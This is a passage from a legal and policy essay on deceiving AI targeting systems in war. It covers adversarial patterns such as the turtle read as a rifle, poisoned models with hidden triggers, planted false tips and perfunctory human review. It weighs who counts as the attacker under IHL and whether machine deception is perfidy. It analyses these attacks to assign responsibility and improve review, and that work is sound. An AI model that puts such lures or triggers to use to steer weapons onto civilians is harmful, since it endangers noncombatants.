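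Devitt, who worked on the proposed humanitarian communications network, offers a test for when blame is fair. The person must understand the situation, be able to intervene and be free to decide. Someone who was misinformed is not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. Under this test, it matters who made the human check so cursory. In a scenario from Walker-Munro and Assaad's *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), a pilot attacks a convoy because his sensor drones have assessed it as military, but it is carrying refugees. He deserves blame if he could have flown past to look and didn't bother, but more of it belongs to whoever wrote his orders if they gave him no time to check.

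Devitt expects society to punish the operators anyway, but she does not test this claim, and past air strikes give some reason to doubt it. After American aircraft destroyed the Kunduz hospital in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan write that generally no one is held responsible in such cases. The crumple zone may therefore protect the system even when few people are punished, because officials call the event human error and leave the system as it was.

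Ben Green (2022) makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments, and found that people mostly cannot do the supervising the policies expect. He also found that the promise of supervision makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, because critics hear that a person will have the last word. He studied civilian government, but armed forces make the same kind of promise. According to JUSTICE, for example, the Israeli military has said that its procedures ensure meaningful human involvement before it attacks targets selected by AI.

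The best reply to Elish and Green is that somebody has to be answerable. An investigator can ask a named officer what was on the screen, what he doubted and who told him to hurry. If no person decided, the investigation may end with a model and a company that denies responsibility for the data. An officer can also refuse to approve a strike, which software will not do unless it is designed to. Pacholska holds the commander who authorizes the weapon responsible, which gives commanders a reason to ask awkward questions before they use it.

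I think this is a good reason to record who decided, but a much weaker reason to trust the decision. Naming the last person in the chain can distract from the people earlier in it. Laurie Blank of Emory University, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, uses the term "temporal accountability collapse" for cases where a classification error dates from a model's training, years before anyone dies from it. Hathaway and Khan, who draw on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties, conclude that prosecuting more individuals would not correct errors that come from faulty systems. They would put more weight on a state's duty to fix those systems. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Neither proposal requires removing the human reviewer.

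### What approval does to the deceiver's gain

A human-approved strike is more useful to a deceiver than an autonomous one in one important way, because it can look deliberate. Saying that an officer watched the civilians and ordered the strike is more damning than saying that a sensor failed. American officials insisted during the war with Iran that people made the final decisions, and a force that has said so can't easily blame its software afterwards. If the officer's name leaks, the deceiver can also use it in propaganda.

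If nobody approved the strike, the deceiver can say that a machine killed people while no human was in control. This is the charge in Kwik's story, and it suits a deceiver who wants the weapon withdrawn. If an officer approved the strike, the striking force can discipline the officer and keep the weapon. Approval is more useful to a deceiver who wants prosecutions or hatred of the enemy's army. It may therefore change the size of the gain in the earlier payoff condition, as well as the chance that the striking force gets the blame, but the experiments are too different from this case to show by how much.

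A careful review reduces the gain in both cases. It makes the strike less likely, and if the strike happens anyway, the reviewer's notes can show what the evidence looked like and where the false part came from. If an officer wrote down that two sources placed a commander in the house, investigators can examine those sources, whereas a click on "approve" records only who approved the strike and when.

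### Telling real review from cover

Armies could measure whether their human review catches mistakes. Suppose that a system nominates 1,000 targets and later checks show that 100 of them were wrong. If reviewers rejected only 10 nominations, they let at least 90 of the mistakes through, however strict the written procedure was. A high rejection rate would not prove that reviewers can recognize mistakes either, because reviewers who rejected 300 nominations at random would stop about 30 mistakes and 270 real targets.

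A better test is to mix known civilian sites into the target nominations during exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. Some of these sites should come with evidence that misleads people as well as software, since a reviewer who catches every image that fools only the software may still accept every false tip. The force should run the test at the speed it expects in war. If a team catches 18 of 20 planted sites with an hour for each but only 5 with a minute for each, the problem is lack of time, which retraining won't solve.

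If officers must justify every delay in writing but not their approvals, most will learn to approve. When an officer rejects a target, the rejection should also reach the records that produced the nomination. The analyst's note about the Minab school reportedly never reached those records.

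## Who is responsible in law, the deceiver or the striking force

A reviewer who made a reasonable mistake may have broken no rule, even if somebody else planned the deaths. In the turtle story, Beta chose the victims whom Alpha's guns shot. IHL places its strictest duties on whoever carries out an attack, so lawyers have to decide whether that was Alpha or Beta. No treaty settles this for AI systems. Kwik warns that if the answer stays unclear, each side can call the other the attacker, and neither will take the precautions that an attacker owes to civilians.

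### Kwik's test

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Handing someone a toy is not violent, but lawyers who work on cyber operations widely accept that an act can be an attack because of its effects, even if the means are harmless. Kwik applies this reasoning to deceptions of AI. Under his test, whether a deception is an attack depends on what the deceiver intended or could foresee.

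In a civilian false positive, the deceiver wants civilians dead, so the lure is the deceiver's own attack. It breaches Article 51(2), which forbids making civilians the object of attack, and may be a war crime under Article 85(3)(a), which requires a willful violation that causes death or serious injury. If the striking force's guns jam, the deceiver has still attacked the civilians, because a failed attack counts when the intent is so direct, but has not committed the Article 85 crime.

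Causing an agnostic false positive, such as making the enemy's drones detect tanks that aren't there, is an attack if the deceiver could foresee that it would kill or injure people, whether soldiers or civilians. Doing this in an open field endangers few people, but in a town the deceiver can expect some of the shots to hit residents, so it takes on an attacker's duties, including proportionality and precautions.

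Whether reducing a system's general accuracy counts as an attack depends on the case. In Kwik's example, a party that makes a system that protects convoys from ambush less accurate in cities can expect it to shoot civilians. But if the party poisons a system that its enemy will use next month, at a time and place the enemy chooses, the harm is too remote to weigh. Poisoning is therefore less likely to count as an attack, unless it includes a hidden trigger that lets the deceiver choose when the error occurs.

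A deceiver whose trick is not an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians. It may not use a trick that will obviously cause a weapon to strike people indiscriminately in a crowded street. But it doesn't have to assess proportionality, as an attacker must, so it matters a good deal whether a deception counts as an attack.

Kwik applies the test to the turtles in his 2024 post for the Lieber Institute. Beta wanted to harm civilians, so it carried out an attack through Alpha's guns when it handed out the figurines. This case is easy because we are told Beta's purpose. Beta might instead have scattered the figurines beside the road to make the guns waste ammunition, and villagers might have picked them up. Beta would still be an attacker if it could foresee this, as it surely could, but it would be guilty of an indiscriminate attack rather than a deliberate attack on civilians.

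The test was designed for adversarial inputs and poisoning. It applies only by analogy to false tips and database entries, which are probably the more practical lures.

### Control, parries and corrupted decisions

Kwik builds on the Oslo Manual (2020), in which a group of experts restated the law on several modern forms of warfare. The manual does not bind states. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long.

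As Kwik reads the Manual's commentary, a hacker who gains only partial control of a weapon becomes responsible if he directs it at a target or category of targets he chooses, or if he intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees that it will become indiscriminate, he may have breached his general duties of care, but the attacker's duties stay with the striking force.

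Beta would be responsible under these criteria because it chose a category of target, people carrying turtles, and wanted civilians killed. However, the rule is about hackers, and Beta never touched the guns' software. Kwik thinks interfering with a system from outside is similar enough to hacking for the rule to apply.

Corn is more doubtful. He accepts that whoever actually controls a weapon may be responsible for its use, but finds it much harder to argue that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control. He also warns that this argument could relieve the striking force of its duty to take precautions. He is writing about false signals that make an enemy misjudge where forces are, and does not discuss the turtles.

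Boothby uses the word "parry" for redirecting violence away from its intended target. A party that parries does not become the attacker, because it isn't trying to use the munition as its own weapon. His 2026 Lieber Institute post makes a similar argument without using the word. If a state deflects a missile without aiming it at something else, the state that fired it remains the violent actor. If a state takes complete control of the missile and uses it to kill, there is a strong case that it has become the attacker. Boothby expects the many cases in between to be difficult.

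The turtles don't fit the idea of a parry. Alpha's guns were not firing at anything, so Beta had no violence to deflect.

The table shows how each view would probably apply. Only Kwik has discussed the turtles himself.

| Deception | Kwik | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtles given to villagers | Deceiver's attack | Deceiver responsible, if this counts as interfering with the weapon | Not a parry, but an unsettled case | Doubtful, since Beta never controlled the guns |
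| False signals that foreseeably draw fire onto a town | Deceiver's attack | Possible breach of the deceiver's duties of care | Probably a parry | Hard to call the deceiver's attack |
| General loss of accuracy | Depends on what the deceiver could foresee | Possible breach of the duties of care, if the harm was foreseeable | Probably a parry | Hard to call the deceiver's attack |

The main disagreement is over civilian deaths that the deceiver foresaw but did not want. Kwik places more responsibility for these deaths on the deceiver than the Oslo Manual does, because even a careful striking force often cannot detect an adversarial input. If the deceiver has no duty to weigh the risk to civilians, nobody will weigh it.

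This argument works well for patterns that people can't see, but less well for an ordinary decoy or false message, which the striking force has some chance of checking. If Kwik's test covered those too, and today's law had applied in 1944, Britain might count as the attacker of its own suburbs for misdirecting the V-1s. Boothby's parry avoids that result, but it would also help a party that steered fire towards a town and claimed it had only wanted the fire to go elsewhere.

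### When the civilians are the deceiver's own

Apart from the turtles, the closest legal hypothetical to a lure for propaganda is *Scenario 27* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online collection of invented cases with legal analysis. State A launches a missile at what it believes is a military target in State B, but because of bad intelligence, the missile is heading for a civilian neighborhood. State B assumes that the missile will hit the military target. Its hackers divert the missile slightly, towards the same neighborhood, after their commander tells them that this will let them accuse State A of a war crime. The missile kills civilians, and investigators can't determine whether the diversion made matters worse.

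According to the toolkit, State A carried out an attack but State B did not. The hackers knowingly directed the missile at a place under State B's own control, so they did not act "against the adversary", which Article 49 requires for an attack. The commander's motive makes no difference because the toolkit excludes motive from the definition of an attack. In another incident in the scenario, State B diverts a missile into a neighborhood in State A, and the toolkit does call that an attack. Corn cites the scenario as echoing Rule 45, but that rule has no exception for a hacker who picks a target on his own side.

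This reading could matter a great deal, because a deceiver looking for propaganda may find it easiest to endanger people in territory it holds, and Article 51(2) would then not apply to the deceiver. Kwik's article does not discuss this problem, which doesn't arise in the turtle story because Alpha occupies the town. By the toolkit's reasoning, the villagers were under the adversary's control even if they were Beta's own citizens.

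A deceiver that escaped Article 51(2) in this way would still be bound by Article 58, which requires each party to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible. Steering a missile towards them is a clear breach. Domestic murder law would presumably apply too, though the government that planned the deaths would be responsible for prosecuting the killers.

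The toolkit's reading follows the wording of the treaty, but it treats a party more leniently for killing its own people than for killing the enemy's. A prosecutor could reply that the operation as a whole was aimed at the enemy, since its purpose was to discredit State A, but damaging a state's reputation is not violence.

### What the striking force still owes

Even if the deceiver counts as an attacker, that does not clear the striking force. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. An army facing human shields may not carry out a disproportionate strike and attribute the excess deaths to whoever put the shields there. Likewise, Alpha must keep its guns reliable, monitor them and intervene if they start shooting villagers, whatever Beta has done.

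Kwik's idea that responsibility "transfers" to the deceiver is hard to reconcile with this. On his account, a striking force that is no longer the attacker keeps its duties to take constant care and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. But it would seem to lose the duties specific to attackers, such as assessing proportionality, an outcome close to what Corn fears.

A better solution would be to judge each party's conduct separately, as the interactive toolkit does even when two states are fighting over control of a missile and it crashes among civilians. The Oslo Manual says it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either side in such a case, but the toolkit still treats the launch as State A's attack. Similarly, Alpha and Beta could both be in breach over the turtles. Separate judgment also suits the order of events, because a reviewer looking at a lure doesn't know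 it is one and has to verify the target as if the attack were entirely his own.

A force's precautions must account for deception it can foresee and identify, but Kwik would not require more. He thinks it would be easier to fault a force that recklessly approved a model built from unsafe data than one that took all reasonable steps and still missed a well-hidden trigger. Boothby similarly refers to known kinds of interference. The turtle experiment dates from 2017, so Alpha could hardly claim that nobody had thought of such a trick, though it might fairly say it could not have spotted this one. Corn asks what armies must do to check where their targeting data comes from and whether anyone has tampered with it, but does not answer.

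Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and Israel and the United States, two of the main users of AI in targeting, have not. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, still forbids them to attack civilians and requires them to take precautions. It also applies in civil wars, where the Protocol generally doesn't, and so binds insurgents. The basic answer about the turtles would therefore be the same for any deceiver. But Article 85 is part of the Protocol, so prosecuting a case outside the Protocol would require another legal basis, such as domestic law or the statute of the International Criminal Court.

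### Perfidy and human shielding

A lure of this kind is not perfidy, though a striking force that discovered one might accuse its enemy of it. Perfidy under Article 37 means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief, as when a soldier raises a white flag and then shoots. The turtles made protected people look like lawful targets, which is the opposite. The article also applies only to killing, injuring or capturing "an adversary" in this way, and the villagers were not Beta's adversaries.

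Beta might then claim that the turtles were a lawful ruse. Article 37 allows decoys, misinformation and even tricks that lead an enemy "to act recklessly". But a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule, and a deliberate attack on civilians breaks one.

Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy by deceiving a machine. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, discusses an official killed by malicious code that his pacemaker accepts as an update from the manufacturer. A majority of the manual's experts thought this was perfidy. Others disagreed because they thought only a human being can place confidence in something.

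Sean Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, defended the minority's view in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020). He argues that a computer follows its program and has no beliefs to betray. He would leave armies to guard their own systems, just as they guard their passwords, which an enemy may lawfully use. He admits the awkward result that killing the official would be perfidy if he had to approve the pacemaker update on his phone, but not if the pacemaker accepted it automatically. He would extend the rule against misusing emblems to cover stickers that only a machine reads as a red cross.

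White, Kwik and Velenczei take the opposite view in their June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute. Their test is whether a false signal made the machine hold its fire as the law requires, regardless of what the machine can believe. If such tricks were legal, the armies that programmed their weapons most faithfully to respect medical signals would be the easiest to exploit and would have a reason to ignore those signals. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the rule refers to deceiving a human, so he seems to have changed his mind.

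The newer view, that the law can treat a machine as deceived, is more convincing for a false medical convoy, because the soldiers it kills suffer the same harm whether it fooled a guard or a sensor. But even on that view the turtles aren't perfidious, because Beta deceived Alpha's guns into shooting rather than into holding fire.

A party could use perfidy as one stage of a longer scheme, by repeatedly attacking from fake ambulances until its enemy began firing on real ones. To find that the party had lured its enemy into striking a real ambulance, a court would also need evidence that the party wanted that result.

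Human shielding fits no better, because the deceiver doesn't want to deter the attack. It also describes the alleged trap in Mosul poorly, since families can't deter an enemy that doesn't know they are there. Making a machine detect civilians who don't exist may well deter an attack, but Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't shielding either, because no real person is in danger.

### When a person decides between the cue and the strike

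With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to strike after the deceiver has planted the lure. In his post for the Lieber Institute, Kwik says the lure only influences the operator, so it is not the proximate cause of the deaths (a cause the law treats as close enough to the deaths for legal responsibility). He leaves open whether it matters how reasonable the operator was, and how far the deceiver had to foresee the operator's mistake.

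One possible comparison is the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. It requires, among other things, that the civilian's act cause harm in "one causal step". Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that laying a mine or booby trap can meet this standard however long the device waits, because the person who laid it decided in advance what it would do. Assembling the parts of a bomb does not meet it, even if the bomb could not exist without that work.

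The turtles resemble a booby trap because Beta chose in advance what would set off the guns. A false database entry that a reviewer must approve is less direct, because another person makes a new decision. The guidance also covers people who play an integral part in a coordinated operation, but the enemy's reviewer isn't coordinating with the deceiver. Still, the guidance was written to decide when an army may target a civilian, not who carried out an attack.

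An example in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* supports holding the deceiver responsible. A unit emails the enemy a false offer to surrender, then ambushes the soldiers sent to accept it. Price agrees that the email proximately caused their deaths, even though their commander decided to send them and the soldiers may never have seen the email. The commander's decision doesn't break the causal chain, because the email was meant to produce it. A reviewer's approval of the strike plays the same role in a lure. But the comparison is imperfect, because the unit that sent the email also did the shooting, while in a lure the deceiver leaves that to the enemy.

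Boothby asks who the perpetrator would be in such a case, the person who fired or the person who interfered with the weapon. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that person is innocent. This seems to describe a deceiver who uses an honest reviewer. However, prosecutors have mainly used the provision against leaders who controlled the people carrying out their crimes, and a deceiver has no such control over an enemy officer.

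The reviewer also makes the harm harder to foresee. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a cue that misled both the machine and the reviewer had a 16 percent chance of leading to a strike. If the deceiver wanted the strike, it is an attacker under Kwik's test despite the low odds. If it was indifferent, the answer depends on whether 16 percent is enough to make the deaths foreseeable, and the law sets no threshold. A deceiver that planted 20 such cues, each with an independent 16 percent chance, would have about a 97 percent chance of causing at least one strike. A court should look at the whole operation, because the deceiver could truthfully say of each cue that a strike was unlikely.

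A reviewer's carelessness raises a different problem. Kwik imagines a tank crew that obeys a false radio order to attack its own side and also kills several people at a market. He says we would blame the crew's stupidity and would not accuse the enemy of failing to take precautions. That may be right if the enemy only wanted to cause confusion. But if the enemy sent the order hoping to kill people at the market, it would be an attacker under Kwik's own test, even though the crew would also be at fault for its carelessness.

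### Proving what the deceiver intended

Kwik hopes his test will mainly help parties who want to obey the law and need to know whether a countermeasure counts as an attack. Someone who plants a lure for propaganda is not one of them. To hold that person to account, investigators have to prove what he intended, and both Kwik and Boothby expect this to be difficult.

The two approaches differ most when the evidence of intent is poor, as it usually will be. If investigators can show that Beta gave out the figurines but not why, Beta is still an attacker under Kwik's test as long as it could foresee the shooting. On Kwik's reading of the Oslo Manual, the same facts would probably show only that Beta breached its duties of care.

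If investigators follow Kwik and look at the technical design, a pattern that makes a classifier output "rifle" is more incriminating than one that merely confuses it, because sentry guns search for people carrying rifles. How the deceiver used the lure could also be evidence. Beta's vendor handed the figurines to people about to walk past the guns, which is hard to explain as an attempt to waste ammunition. A press statement drafted before the shooting would be stronger evidence still. In the toolkit's case, the commander's remark about accusing State A would be the best evidence of what he wanted, if anyone who heard it was willing to testify.

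The deceiver would hold much of this evidence, and Kwik notes that the deceiver could quickly remove the pattern once the trick had worked. If the deceiver had used AI to design the lure, it could also say that the software had found the trick by itself. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect states to offer similar excuses for machine-made perfidy, and think investigators would need access to the system and its design history to test those excuses.

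The striking force's records could prove that the enemy planted the target. They could also show that the force ignored a warning or approved the strike in a few seconds, so its lawyers may advise against releasing them even when the force was lured.
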